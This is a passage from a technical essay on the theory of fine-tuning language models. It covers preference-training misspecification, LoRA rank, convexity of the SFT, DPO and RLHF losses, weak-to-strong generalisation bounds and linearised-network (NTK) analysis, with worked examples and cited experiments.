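The second assumption allows misspecification but measures it only on the dataset. Yang and colleagues expect $\varepsilon$ to be small for networks with more weights than examples. The third assumption is more demanding than it looks. They give an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ for every pair at once, but if each pair has only one label, its estimated probability is 0 or 1 however many other pairs the developer adds. The last assumption is weaker than requiring training to reach the exact optimum, and they show how to check it from the training loss if the preference probabilities meet a further condition.

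### Why fitting the data isn't enough

That expectation is the main argument against worrying about misspecification. Large networks can fit almost any finite dataset, even one with random labels. A hundred thousand comparisons specify a hundred thousand reward gaps, and a network with billions of weights has more than enough parameters to fit them all.

The three-response example shows why this isn't enough. If all the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, setting $\theta=0.1$ gives the one-weight policy exactly the right preference probability. Its loss is then as low as a tabular policy could achieve, both on these comparisons and on new ones between the same two responses. The harm comes from response 2, whose probability depends on the same weight. A real network has many more weights, but there are also far more responses outside its data, and changing the weights to fit one response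 alters the probabilities of others that nobody has judged.

Counting parameters can't show that a large network is badly misspecified, either. Human preferences have a lot of structure, so a network that couldn't represent an arbitrary reward might still represent the real one well. In Gopalan and colleagues' formula, if the target is realisable, the weighted sum has its minimum at the true preferences for any positive weights. A developer could therefore partially test for misspecification by training twice on the same comparisons, counting some kinds of pair more heavily the second time. If the two policies differ more than policies from two runs with the same weighting would, and more data doesn't shrink the difference, that is evidence of misspecification. The test can't reveal errors on responses absent from the data, and with a deep network the optimiser might find different solutions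 for reasons unrelated to misspecification.

### What a low-rank change can express

With LoRA, the developer limits what training can express by choosing the rank $r$, which is the number of columns in the first of LoRA's two thin matrices and the number of rows in the second. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million entries, but at rank 4 LoRA trains only 32,768 numbers for it.

A low rank can rule out some policies. Suppose LoRA changes only the output matrix, with rank 1. For every prompt, the change in the next-token scores is a multiple of one fixed list of numbers. Suppose "Yes" has the highest number in that list, "No" the lowest, and "Sorry" one in between. A positive multiple favours "Yes" and a negative one favours "No", but no multiple raises "Sorry" relative to both. If the three words start out equally likely on every prompt, training can't make each one the most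 likely of the three on a different kind of prompt. Rank 2 is enough, provided the network represents the three kinds of prompt differently enough.

LoRA applied to every layer can express much more than LoRA applied to one. In a stack of purely linear layers, a rank-$r$ change to one layer alters the overall map by a matrix of rank at most $r$, so rank-$r$ changes to $L$ layers can alter it by rank at most $rL$. With rank 4 and 32 layers, the limit is 128, out of a possible 4,096. A transformer isn't linear, so this is only a rough guide.

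Whether the rank limit matters depends on how much information the model must learn from the data. A comparison provides at most one bit, so 100,000 comparisons provide at most 100,000 bits. A rank-4 change to a single matrix contains 32,768 numbers, which take up about 524,000 bits at 16 bits each. A hundred thousand demonstrations of 500 tokens contain 50 million tokens, which can hold far more information than the comparisons. Rank should therefore limit supervised fine-tuning on large datasets sooner than preference training, though a low-rank change with enough room to store the labels may still be unable to represent the best policy.

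Gopalan and colleagues varied how much of the network they trained with DPO and AuxDPO. Accuracy generally rose as they unfroze more blocks, with diminishing returns beyond 75% of the blocks. AuxDPO's lead over DPO was significant when they trained only the last block, or only rank-4 LoRA matrices in that block's attention layer. This fits the theory, since misspecification should be worst when the policy is least expressive. But these LoRA runs differed from full fine-tuning in both the rank and the number of blocks trained, so we can't tell from them how much of the loss came from rank.

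The location of the trainable weights may well matter more than their number. In Wu and colleagues' experiments on Llama-3-8B, applying LoRA throughout the network worked far better than training only the last layer, although that model's output matrix has about 525 million weights, many more than LoRA usually trains. Isolating the effect of rank would require varying it while keeping LoRA in the same layers, and repeating this for datasets of different sizes.

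## Convex losses and convex sets of functions

Theorems about fine-tuning use the word "convex" in three senses, all of which involve mixing two things. The mixture of $u$ and $v$ with share $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 is $\lambda u+(1-\lambda)v$. A function $F$ is convex if, for every $u$, $v$ and $\lambda$,

$$F(\lambda u+(1-\lambda)v)\;\le\;\lambda F(u)+(1-\lambda)F(v)$$

In other words, a straight line between two points on the graph never goes below the graph. For differentiable functions, this is equivalent to the condition on tangents in the first section. A function is concave if its negative is convex.

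- A loss is convex in the model's outputs if the inequality holds when $u$ and $v$ are outputs, such as scores or predicted numbers.
- A loss is convex in the weights if the inequality holds when $u$ and $v$ are settings of the weights.
- A set of functions is convex if it contains every mixture of any two of its members. If we take two settings of the weights and average the two models' outputs on every prompt, some third setting must produce exactly those averages.

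Whether a loss is convex in the network's outputs depends only on the loss formula. Squared error is convex in the outputs, and the supervised loss is convex in the scores, whatever network produces them. Convexity in the weights and convexity of the set of functions depend on the network, and generally neither holds for deep networks. Proofs that training converges often require a loss that is convex in the weights, and the best-known theorem about strong models learning from weak supervisors requires a convex set of functions.

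### Log-linear policies

In a log-linear policy the scores are weighted sums of fixed features, and a convex function of a weighted sum is convex in the weights. The supervised loss on one example is

$$-\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)+\log\sum_{y'}e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x,y')}$$

If the weights move in a direction $v$, the curvature of this loss equals the variance of $v\cdot\phi(x,y')$ over responses $y'$ drawn from the policy. A variance can't be negative, so the loss is convex. For DPO, write $z$ for the difference between the features of the preferred and rejected responses, and $m=\beta(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})\cdot z$ for the margin. The curvature is $\beta^2\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))(v\cdot z)^2$, which can't be negative either. (Fernando and colleagues print this without the factor $1-\sigma(m)$, a slip that doesn't affect the conclusion.)

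Every local minimum of a convex loss is a global minimum. If some other weights had a lower loss, the loss would start to fall as soon as one moved in a straight line towards them, so the current weights couldn't be a local minimum. Training therefore can't get trapped at a bad solution, wherever it starts, and the average loss gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, as in the proof in the first section. Convexity doesn't guarantee that a minimum exists, though. If a log-linear policy can rank every pair in the data correctly, the DPO loss keeps falling towards zero as the weights grow but never reaches it.

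The convexity result for DPO holds in fewer cases than the one for supervised fine-tuning. When a developer trains only a language model's output matrix, the supervised loss is convex for responses of any length, because the demonstration fixes the tokens to predict and each one adds a convex term. The DPO loss may not be convex when responses have more than one token. Suppose training can change only the probability of the rejected response's last token, which is $\sigma(w)$ and starts at one half. The loss on the pair is then $\log\big(1+(2\sigma(w))^\beta\big)$, which stays between 0 and $\log(1+2^\beta)$ for every $w$. A convex function on the whole real line that is bounded above must be constant, and this loss isn't constant, so it isn't convex. The convexity proof for DPO covers single-token responses, or policies that assign features to whole responses, but not ordinary chat answers.

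### Why the RLHF objective is different

The RLHF objective is concave in the policy's probabilities, because the expected reward is linear in them and the KL penalty is convex. It isn't concave in the weights, even for a log-linear policy. The expected reward alone already gave an S-shaped curve for two responses worth 1 and 0, and the KL penalty doesn't cure this. If $\theta$ is the difference between their scores and $p=\sigma(\theta)$, the slope of the full objective is

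$$p(1-p)\big(1-\beta(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

With $\beta=0.1$ and $\theta_{\text{ref}}=0$, the objective is concave only when $\theta$ is between about $-0.2$ and 11. Its only stationary point is still the maximum at $\theta=10$, so the lack of concavity creates a plateau but no false maxima. If the reference policy gives the better response a probability of one in a million, the slope at the start is also about one in a million. At the same point, the slope of the DPO loss on a pair that the better response won is 0.05.

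With three responses, gradient ascent can get stuck at a local maximum that is not the global one. Suppose a policy with a single weight $\theta$ has features $-1$, 0 and 1 for responses with rewards 1, 0 and 2, and starts at $\theta_{\text{ref}}=-2$, where the probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. A small increase in $\theta$ moves probability mostly from the first response to the second, which has reward 0, so gradient ascent lowers $\theta$ instead. With $\beta=0.1$, it settles near $\theta=-12$, where the policy almost always gives the first response and the objective is 0.99. The best value, 1.59, is at $\theta=18$, where the policy almost always gives the third response.

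A tabular policy would escape, because it can make the third response more likely without changing the probability of the second. DPO also escapes, because its loss is convex here. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, it reaches $\theta\approx2.3$ from any start, with an expected reward of 1.80. In the previous section, RLHF with a perfect reward model found the best representable policy even when DPO might not, but that result assumed perfect optimisation, and gradient ascent may not find that policy when the objective isn't concave.

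### A LoRA with one number

Training more than one layer makes the loss nonconvex in the weights, even for a loss as simple as squared error. Suppose the ideal change to some weight is 1. LoRA represents the change as a product of two matrices, so if each matrix is a single number, $a$ and $b$, the squared error is $(ab-1)^2$. This loss is 0 at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ but 1 at their midpoint, $(0,0)$, so it isn't convex in $a$ and $b$, although it is convex in the product $ab$.

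Keeping both parameters on the same side of zero does not make the loss convex either. The loss is also 0 at $(2,\tfrac12)$ and $(\tfrac12,2)$ but 0.32 at their midpoint, because the minima form a curve and the midpoint is not on it.

Gradient descent still works well on this loss. LoRA usually starts with one matrix random and the other at zero, which corresponds here to a point such as $(1,0)$. From there, very small steps lead to a minimum near $(1.27,0.79)$. At every step, the inner product of the gradient and the displacement from that minimum is between 1.57 and 2 times the remaining loss, so the inequality that the $1/\sqrt T$ proof needs holds throughout.

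### Two convex losses in turn

A guarantee for each training stage doesn't add up to a guarantee for the sequence. Fernando and colleagues proved their forgetting theorem for losses that are both convex. Their example has a single weight, one comparison for the DPO stage and one demonstration for the supervised stage:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=\log\big(1+e^{5+\theta/2}\big),\qquad L_{\text{SFT}}=\log\big(1+e^{-\theta/2}\big)$$

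The DPO loss falls as $\theta$ decreases, and the supervised loss falls as $\theta$ increases. (These formulas correspond to a reference weight of $-10$, though the paper gives $-5$.) The average of the two losses is lowest at $\theta=-5$, where each is 2.58. If the developer runs DPO first for long enough, $\theta$ drops below $-10$. An equally long supervised stage then brings $\theta$ back above zero. At $\theta=0$ the supervised loss is 0.69 but the DPO loss is 5.01, and their average is 0.27 above its minimum.

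Training for longer makes the result worse. The supervised loss has no minimum, so minimizing it keeps increasing $\theta$, ever more slowly but without limit, and the DPO loss rises with $\theta$. The theorem covers every weighting in which both losses have positive weight. The proof covers only equal weights, but it extends to the others because $\theta$ grows without limit.

In this example, a single weight has to fit both datasets, so they conflict more than they would have to in a network with billions of weights. But Fernando and colleagues also give an example with two weights in which some settings are good for both losses, and training in sequence still misses them because the loss in the second stage doesn't depend on the first dataset.

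The proposed remedy is to choose each step at random, taking a DPO step with probability $\lambda$ and a supervised step otherwise. On average this gives the gradient of the mixed loss $\lambda L_{\text{DPO}}+(1-\lambda)L_{\text{SFT}}$, which is convex because both its parts are. The method is therefore ordinary stochastic gradient descent on one convex loss, and the classic proof applies. After $T$ steps, the expected gap to the best mixed loss is of order $\log T/\sqrt T$. The extra logarithm appears because this bound is for the final weights, whereas the classic bound is for the average loss over the run. To get the stronger result, the proof has to use convexity a second time to compare late weights with earlier ones.

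Fernando and colleagues tested the method on Pythia-1B and Llama-3-8B with LoRA matrices in the attention layers. Those models aren't log-linear, and their losses aren't convex in the LoRA weights, so neither theorem applies. For Llama, GPT-4-Turbo compared the trained model's answers with those in a preference dataset. The win rates, in per cent, were:

| Share of training on DPO | In sequence | Both losses at every step | Alternating | Adaptive |
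|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 57.2 | 81.9 | 88.3 | 86.6 |
| 50% | 65.6 | 84.2 | 85.8 | 86.1 |
| 75% | 59.4 | 88.4 | 87.3 | 83.8 |

The adaptive method trains on whichever loss is further above its best value, and it has no convergence theorem. Computing both losses at every step worked about as well as alternating but took up to 58% longer than training in sequence. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the methods differed by at most 3.2 points at any share.

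Alternating looks like the better practice, but these experiments don't establish whether it did better for the reason given in the proof. On Pythia, with DPO first, the sequential runs ended up biased towards the supervised loss even after five DPO passes and only one supervised pass, much as the theorem would suggest. But in the Llama runs the supervised stage came first, so the model can't have forgotten its preference training during a later supervised stage. It may instead have forgotten the supervised data, which consisted of GPT-4's answers. Since a GPT-4 model was also the judge, that could have lowered the win rate. The alternating runs also had a stopping rule that the sequential ones lacked.

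### Measuring convexity during training

Since the proof needs an inequality along the path that training takes, one can measure how far that inequality holds. Tran and colleagues used two quantities. The convexity gap compares the current weights $\theta_t$ with some other weights $u$:

$$F(\theta_t)-F(u)-\nabla F(\theta_t)\cdot(\theta_t-u)$$

For a convex loss, this gap is never positive. For example, with the loss $w^2$, current weight $w=1$ and comparison weight $u=2$, the gap is $1-4+2=-1$. They took $u$ to be the weights one step earlier, computed the gap on the current batch of examples, and averaged it over many steps. A positive average means the loss is non-convex at the scale of single steps.

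The convexity ratio looks at the larger scale. It compares the two sides of the inequality over a whole run:

$$K=\frac{\sum_t\nabla F(\theta_t)\cdot(\theta_t-\theta^*)}{\sum_t\big(F(\theta_t)-F(\theta^*)\big)}$$

Here $\theta^*$ stands for the final weights of an earlier training run, since nobody knows the true minimum. Tran and colleagues estimated $F$ and its gradient on the full dataset for the image models and on batches of 100,000 for the language models. They trained each network with AdamW and with SGDM (stochastic gradient descent with momentum).

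| Run | Average gap between successive steps | Convexity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 (small images) | Negative | Above 1 with AdamW; always above 0.5 with SGDM |
| BERT on web text | Changes sign | Between 0.1 and 1 |
| GPT-2 on the Pile, a text collection | Negative | Negative |
| ResNet-18 on ImageNet (larger images) | Positive | Fails much as for GPT-2 |

The architecture was the same for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so the difference in results came from the data. The two measurements in the GPT-2 row are compatible because they cover different distances. From one step to the next, the loss curved upwards, as a convex loss would, but over the whole run, moving downhill took the weights away from $\theta^*$ rather than towards it.

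The proof still works with a ratio of 0.1. As the first section showed, a ratio of at least $K$ multiplies the classic bound by $1/K$. With $K=0.1$ the bound is ten times larger, and bringing it back down takes a hundred times as many steps. The ratio can also shrink during training, as long as it shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt T$. The proof doesn't work with a negative ratio, because the classic argument only limits the numerator from above, and a negative numerator satisfies that limit however large the loss gaps are.

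However, a negative ratio rules out the proof only for the particular $\theta^*$ used in the formula. In the one-number LoRA, the run from $(1,0)$ has a ratio of at least 1.57 when $\theta^*$ is the run's own endpoint, but the ratio is negative throughout when $\theta^*$ is the mirror image of that endpoint, which is an equally good minimum. Deep networks have many such equivalent solutions, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the function unchanged. GPT-2's negative ratio may therefore reflect the earlier run as well as the shape of the loss.

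These measurements come from networks trained from scratch before 2025, and the language models had only 110 and 124 million weights. Fine-tuning could well look more convex, because it starts from weights that are already good and two runs from the same checkpoint are less likely to end in mirror-image solutions. If the weights move so little that a linearised network describes training accurately, the loss is convex again, as the next section discusses. But the reinforcement learning objective isn't concave even in the log-linear case, so results for a supervised loss wouldn't carry over. A developer who wants to rely on a convex bound can measure the ratio with fairly little compute by saving checkpoints during the run and computing one large-batch gradient at each.

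### When a student outperforms its teacher

Results that assume a convex set of functions address a different question, which is how good the model is once training has succeeded. People who judge answers from a model more capable than themselves are weak supervisors, and the model may learn to copy their mistakes. In 2023, a team at OpenAI studied a stand-in for this problem by fine-tuning GPT-4 on labels produced by a model like GPT-2. GPT-4 did better than the weaker model, an effect called weak-to-strong generalisation, but not as well as when it trained on correct labels.

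Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that it must happen under certain conditions. Their theorem is about regression, where each answer is a number. The student has a frozen internal representation, and fine-tuning picks a function of that representation from a set $\mathcal F$. Write $f^*$ for the true answers, $w$ for the teacher's, $s$ for the student's, and $\|f-g\|^2$ for the mean squared difference between two functions over the distribution of prompts. The theorem has three conditions:

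- $\mathcal F$ is a convex set.
- The truth is realisable, so some function in $\mathcal F$ gives $f^*$ exactly.
- The student is the function in $\mathcal F$ with the smallest mean squared difference from the teacher.

Then

$$\|s-f^*\|^2\;\le\;\|w-f^*\|^2-\|s-w\|^2$$

The student's error is at most the teacher's error minus the disagreement between student and teacher, which Charikar and colleagues call the misfit. The teacher can be any function.

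The proof is short. For any $t$ between 0 and 1, the mixture $s+t(f^*-s)$ belongs to $\mathcal F$, because $s$ and $f^*$ do and the set is convex. It can't be closer to the teacher than $s$ is, so

$$\|s-w\|^2\le\|s-w\|^2+2t\,\langle f^*-s,\;s-w\rangle+t^2\|f^*-s\|^2$$

where the angle brackets denote the average over prompts of the product of the two differences. Cancel $\|s-w\|^2$, divide by $t$ and let $t$ shrink to zero, and what remains is $\langle f^*-s,\,s-w\rangle\ge0$. Finally, write $f^*-w$ as $(f^*-s)+(s-w)$ and expand the square:

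$$\|f^*-w\|^2=\|f^*-s\|^2+\|s-w\|^2+2\langle f^*-s,\;s-w\rangle$$

The last term is nonnegative, so dropping it gives the theorem. Geometrically, the student is the point in the set closest to the teacher, and the angle at the student between the directions to the truth and the teacher is at least 90 degrees. The proof uses convexity and realisability in only one step, where together they ensure that the mixture is in the set.

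Suppose there are two prompts, the true answers are $(0,0)$, and the teacher's are $(1,2)$. If we add up squared errors instead of averaging them, the teacher's error is $1+4=5$. If the student can give any answer to the first prompt but only 0 to the second, its possible answers form the horizontal axis, which is a convex set. The point on that axis nearest the teacher's answers is $(1,0)$. The disagreement is 4 and the student's error is 1, which equals the theorem's upper bound of $5-4$.

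Now suppose the student can represent only two functions, the true function $(0,0)$ and $(2,3)$. The squared distance from the teacher is 5 for $(0,0)$ and only 2 for $(2,3)$, so the student learns $(2,3)$. Its error is 13, far above the bound of 3 that the inequality would give. If we allow mixtures of the two functions, the set becomes the line segment between them. The nearest point to the teacher is then about $(1.23,1.85)$, and the error falls to 4.92, slightly below the teacher's error of 5.

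### What the disagreement can reveal

The last example shows that a convex set doesn't guarantee a large gain. If the student can match the teacher exactly, their disagreement is zero and so is the guaranteed improvement. A larger set of functions is more likely to satisfy realisability, but the gain depends on the set being too small to contain the teacher's mistakes. A tabular student, for example, satisfies the convexity and realisability conditions whatever the true function is, but it copies every error the teacher makes. A large network that trains all its weights until it fits the weak labels comes close to this case.

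Worse, the same disagreement can accompany either a fall or a rise in error, depending on whether the truth is realisable. Suppose the student must still answer 0 to the second prompt, but the teacher's answers $(1,2)$ are correct. The student still chooses $(1,0)$ and the disagreement is still 4, but the student's error is now 4 while the teacher's is 0. A developer without correct labels could not distinguish the two cases, because the teacher, student and disagreement are the same in both. Weak supervision matters most when nobody has correct labels, and in that setting the developer has to defend realisability by argument.

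Charikar and colleagues produced this reversal in simulations. With a shallow network as teacher and a deeper one as student, the gain almost exactly equaled the disagreement. When they swapped the roles, the disagreement matched the loss in accuracy instead. It also matched the loss with the deeper network as student when both networks had too little data to learn their representations well, because the shallower one then learned the better representation. In this theory, a "strong" model is one with good features, not necessarily one with more layers.

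They also drop the assumptions of realisability and unlimited data. If the best function in $\mathcal F$ has an error of $\varepsilon$ and the student is trained on $n$ i.i.d. examples, the bound gains a term of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ and others of order $n^{-1/4}$. These corrections are large, since an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 adds about 0.1 and halving the $n^{-1/4}$ terms takes sixteen times as many examples.

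The corrections matter in their experiments on molecules. The student was a 12-layer transformer that predicted properties such as how readily a compound dissolves in fat, and the teachers were two-layer transformers of various widths. For the fat-solubility data, Charikar and colleagues compare the student's true error with the teacher's error minus the disagreement for eight teachers. The true error is higher in every case, by 0.04 to 0.17 on errors of about 1.1 to 1.2, so the exact inequality never holds. The teacher's error minus the disagreement was still useful for choosing a teacher, because the teacher with the lowest value, 0.90, also produced the best student, with an error of 1.07.

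### Classification and other losses

Language models output probabilities, and developers usually train them with cross-entropy rather than squared error. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends the theorem to KL divergence but still assumes a convex set of functions. It defends this assumption as realistic by citing the common practice of tuning only the last linear layer. The defence works for regression, because a mixture of two linear functions is linear, but it fails for classification, because the scores pass through a softmax and a mixture of two such models' probabilities is generally not the output of any single one.

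The linear scores $wx$, with one weight $w$ and input $x$, form a convex set of functions, but the probabilities $\sigma(wx)$ computed from them don't. For example, averaging the probabilities from the classifiers with $w=0$ and $w=4$ gives 74.1% at $x=1$ and 75.0% at $x=2$. No single classifier $\sigma(wx)$ gives both values, since one that gives 74.1% at $x=1$ must give 89.1% at $x=2$.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, found a way round this. They first show that the geometry of the proof holds for any Bregman divergence, a measure of how far a convex function at one point lies above its tangent at another. Squared distance and KL divergence are both examples. (So, with its sign reversed, is the convexity gap when the loss is strictly convex.) For probabilities, their inequality is

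$$\text{student's cross-entropy}\;\le\;\text{teacher's cross-entropy}-D_{\text{KL}}(s\,\|\,w)$$

where both cross-entropies are on the true labels and the divergence is an average over inputs. The student has to minimise $D_{\text{KL}}(s\,\|\,w)$, with its own probabilities first. Ordinary fine-tuning on a teacher's probabilities minimises the divergence in the other direction, $D_{\text{KL}}(w\,\|\,s)$.

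Mulgund and Pabbaraju make the set nearly convex by giving the student $k$ output layers, or heads, and using a weighted average of their probabilities. The inequality then holds with an extra error of order $\sqrt{c/k}$ for $c$ classes, if the truth is realisable and the heads' probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. However, the reversed loss with many heads isn't convex in the heads' weights, unlike cross-entropy with a single head, so training may fail to find the best student.

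Ordinary cross-entropy training with a single head does have a guarantee of its own, which one can check directly. At the minimum, the difference $w-s$ is uncorrelated with every feature. If the truth is also a logistic function of those features, it follows that, on average over inputs,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(s\,\|\,f^*)=D_{\text{KL}}(w\,\|\,f^*)-D_{\text{KL}}(w\,\|\,s)$$

So the student improves on the teacher here too, but by a measure that penalizes overconfidence only lightly. If the true probability is 50% and the student's is one in a million, the divergence on the left is only 0.69, while the divergence corresponding to cross-entropy on true labels is 6.2.

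Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested their recipe with GPT-2 as the teacher and three larger GPT-2 models as students, on four text classification datasets. They trained only the heads, with $k=100$. Every student had a lower test loss than its teacher, and the larger students disagreed with the teacher more and did better. But the disagreement was consistently larger than the gain, which contradicts the inequality unless its error term makes up the difference. The main reason seems to be that the truth wasn't realisable. Even students trained on correct labels kept a substantial loss. Gain and disagreement matched much better when both losses were measured against the best student's predictions instead of the true labels, though this check still requires correct labels.

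On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 100 heads, $\sqrt{c/k}$ is about 3.2, so the theorem guarantees very little, and adding heads didn't shrink the discrepancy, although it did on the other datasets. The experiments left out a fifth text dataset, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, because no model seemed to do better than chance on it in OpenAI's earlier results. Unfortunately, it is the only one of the five made up of human preferences about a chat assistant's answers.

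All of these theorems keep the student's representation frozen, which developers seldom do. Once several layers can change, the set of functions is generally not convex, because computing the average of two networks' outputs generally takes a larger network than either. Even LoRA on a single matrix gives a non-convex set, since the average of two rank-1 changes can have rank 2, which a rank-1 LoRA can't represent. Charikar and colleagues report that their results held at least qualitatively in experiments with non-convex sets. The OpenAI team trained whole networks and also saw students outperform their teachers, so the effect doesn't require a convex set. The student with two functions and an error of 13 shows that the effect isn't guaranteed without one.

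## Small weight changes and linearised networks

The theorems about students and teachers in the previous section kept the network's internal representation frozen. A less drastic simplification lets every weight change, but assumes that the changes are small enough for the output to be almost a linear function of them. Write $f(x;\theta)$ for one output of the network, such as the score of one token, and $\theta_0$ for the weights at which fine-tuning starts. The linearised network is the first-order expansion

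$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta)=f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

The linearised network is linear in the weights but is as complicated a function of the prompt as the original network. The gradient $\nabla f(x;\theta_0)$ acts as a fixed list of features, one for each weight.

Averaging two settings of a linearised network's weights also averages its outputs. Any loss that is convex in the outputs is therefore convex in the weights, and gradient descent can't get trapped at a bad local minimum. For a language model, whether the loss is convex depends on which output we linearise. Linear token scores make the supervised loss convex, but the DPO loss on long responses is convex only if the log-probability of the whole response is linear. The RLHF objective isn't concave even for a log-linear policy, so linearising the scores doesn't give the same guarantee there.

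Suppose training takes one step on an example $x'$, and the slope of the loss with respect to the output is $\ell'$. The weights move by $-\eta\,\ell'\,\nabla f(x';\theta_0)$, so the output on another prompt $x$ changes by

$$-\eta\,\ell'\,K(x,x'),\qquad K(x,x')=\nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla f(x';\theta_0)$$

The function $K$, called the neural tangent kernel (NTK), measures how much training on one prompt affects the output on another. If $K(x',x')=4$ and $K(x,x')=2$, then training on $x'$ until its output rises by 1 raises the output on $x$ by 0.5. In a linearised network the kernel never changes, so with squared error one can calculate the result of a training run from the kernel and the labels.

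### What has to stay small

In a network with two weights and output $ab$, we can raise the output from 1 to 2 by increasing both weights from 1 to 1.414. The linearised network gives 1.83 at the new weights, and the kernel, $a^2+b^2$, doubles. If both weights start at 10 instead, we can raise the output from 100 to 101 by increasing them to 10.05. The linearised network then gives 100.998, and the kernel grows by only 1%.

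The output rose by 1 both times, but the weights hardly had to move from the second starting point because the gradients there were larger. For the linear approximation to hold, the gradients must change little over the run relative to their own size. A small weight change helps only if the gradients change slowly along the way.

Very wide networks can be nearly linear because many weights each move a little and their effects on the output add up. The scale of the output also matters. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment on a small network with 200 hidden units whose output is multiplied by a constant. With a multiplier of 30, the weights barely moved, although the loss fell. With a multiplier of 0.1, the weights grew and lined up with the directions that mattered for the task. A linearised network can't reproduce this because its features are fixed.

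*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) splits the assumption into two conditions. First, each step must change the output by about as much as the gradient at the current weights predicts. Second, that gradient must stay close to its value before training. A small learning rate is enough to meet the first condition in any smooth network. The second is much harder to meet, because many small steps can add up to a large change in the gradients.

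### Training only the last layer

When a developer trains only the output matrix, the scores are exactly linear in the trainable weights, however far those weights move. If $h(x)$ is the network's internal representation of a prompt $x$, the kernel between the scores of the same token on prompts $x$ and $x'$ is $h(x)\cdot h(x')$. The kernel between the scores of different tokens is zero.

The kernel of the full network is a sum with one term for each layer, and this is the last layer's term. A last-layer analysis leaves out the other terms, so it ignores every effect of training on the representation. Im and Li's theorem about diverse values relies on this kind of analysis. Their other paper on DPO, *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (2024), uses the same simplification to show that DPO learns a behaviour sooner when the statements that fit it and the statements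 that oppose it lie further apart in the representation. If all layers are trainable, training can itself push the two groups apart, so the model might learn behaviours in a different order.

### Evidence from fine-tuned classifiers

Malladi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether fine-tuning of language models is nearly linear. They took RoBERTa-base, a model with about 125 million weights that fills in masked words, and turned 14 classification tasks into fill-in-the-blank problems. To classify a film review, for example, the model might choose between "great" and "terrible" in a sentence added after the review. There were 16 or 64 training examples per class. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with a prediction calculated from the kernel at the starting weights. Some of the accuracies with 64 examples per class, in per cent, were:

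| Task | Fine-tuning | Kernel | Did training itself look linear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 89.7 | 89.2 | Yes |
| MR (sentiment of film reviews) | 85.6 | 86.4 | Yes |
| CR (sentiment of product reviews) | 94.3 | 93.7 | Yes |
| AG News (topic of a news story) | 86.8 | 85.6 | Not with Adam |
| QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) | 72.8 | 67.3 | No |
| MNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 68.7 | 60.4 | No |
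| SNLI (the same, for picture captions) | 77.3 | 65.5 | No |
| TREC (type of question) | 93.2 | 77.8 | No |

A good kernel prediction shows only that the starting gradients are useful features. Real training may reach the same accuracy in a different way, so Malladi and colleagues also checked the two conditions. They counted eight of the 14 tasks as consistently showing kernel behaviour. MPQA, in which short phrases are classified as positive or negative, was not one of the eight, and neither were the lower tasks in the table.

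Their hand-chosen thresholds were generous. The linearised network had to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the relative change in the kernel had to stay below 2. A kernel entry that triples has a relative change of 2, so a kernel could pass this test while being far from constant.

To explain the pattern, they prove that fine-tuning becomes linear as the network gets wider if an infinitely wide pre-trained model with the same prompt would already solve the task, because very little then has to change. The prompts for the failed tasks were indeed poor. TREC's was just a colon, and those for MNLI and SNLI produced ungrammatical sentences. Replacing the prompt with a new output layer also widened the gap between the kernel and fine-tuning, from about 3 points to as much as 16 on some tasks.

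But the explanation doesn't fit every task. The kernel did badly on MNLI and SNLI, where RoBERTa was already much better than chance, but did well on RTE, a similar task where RoBERTa was close to chance. The theorem's condition is also awkward for alignment training, which often aims to make a model do what it wouldn't have done before, such as refusing a request it used to answer.

Whether the linear approximation holds also depends on the optimiser. The kernel worked on AG News, but the learning rate that gave the best accuracy with Adam took training out of the linear regime. Adam also needs a different kernel, because its updates early in training depend mainly on the signs of the gradients rather than their sizes. Malladi and colleagues derive a kernel for this early phase, and cite work showing that no kernel describes Adam in general when batches are large.

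Simon and colleagues cite these results as evidence that language models are fine-tuned in a nearly linear regime. That is a fair summary for a few dozen examples and a well-chosen prompt, but Amazon's supervised stage used nine million examples, far more than these results cover.

### Imposing the regime

Phan, Cha and colleagues (2025) state in *Toward a Holistic Approach to Continual Model Merging* that fine-tuning largely stays near the linear approximation, but they train the linearised network itself, so their results don't test this claim.

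Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ for moving away from the starting weights. They switch it off whenever it might stop the training error from falling. Let $R$ be the size of the initial error, and suppose that near the start the outputs change by at most $G$ times the change in the weights. For squared error and a constant penalty, they show that after training time $t$

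$$\|\theta_t-\theta_0\|\;\le\;2GR\,\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}$$

With the penalty, the distance can never exceed $2GR/\lambda$. Without it, the bound is $2GRt$, which grows for as long as training continues.

A second theorem turns this into a bound on the difference between the network's outputs and those of the linearised network. If the gradients change by at most $H$ times the change in the weights, the difference is at most

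$$2G^2R\Big(\frac{4HR}{\lambda}+1\Big)\Big(t-\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}\Big)$$

For an exactly linear network, $H$ is zero and the difference should be zero, but this bound is zero only without a penalty and otherwise increases with $\lambda$. This is because the proof applies the penalty to the real network but not to the linearised one. A strong penalty keeps the real network close to its starting point while the linearised one trains freely, so their outputs differ even if linearisation is perfect. Applying the same penalty to both networks would remove the problem.

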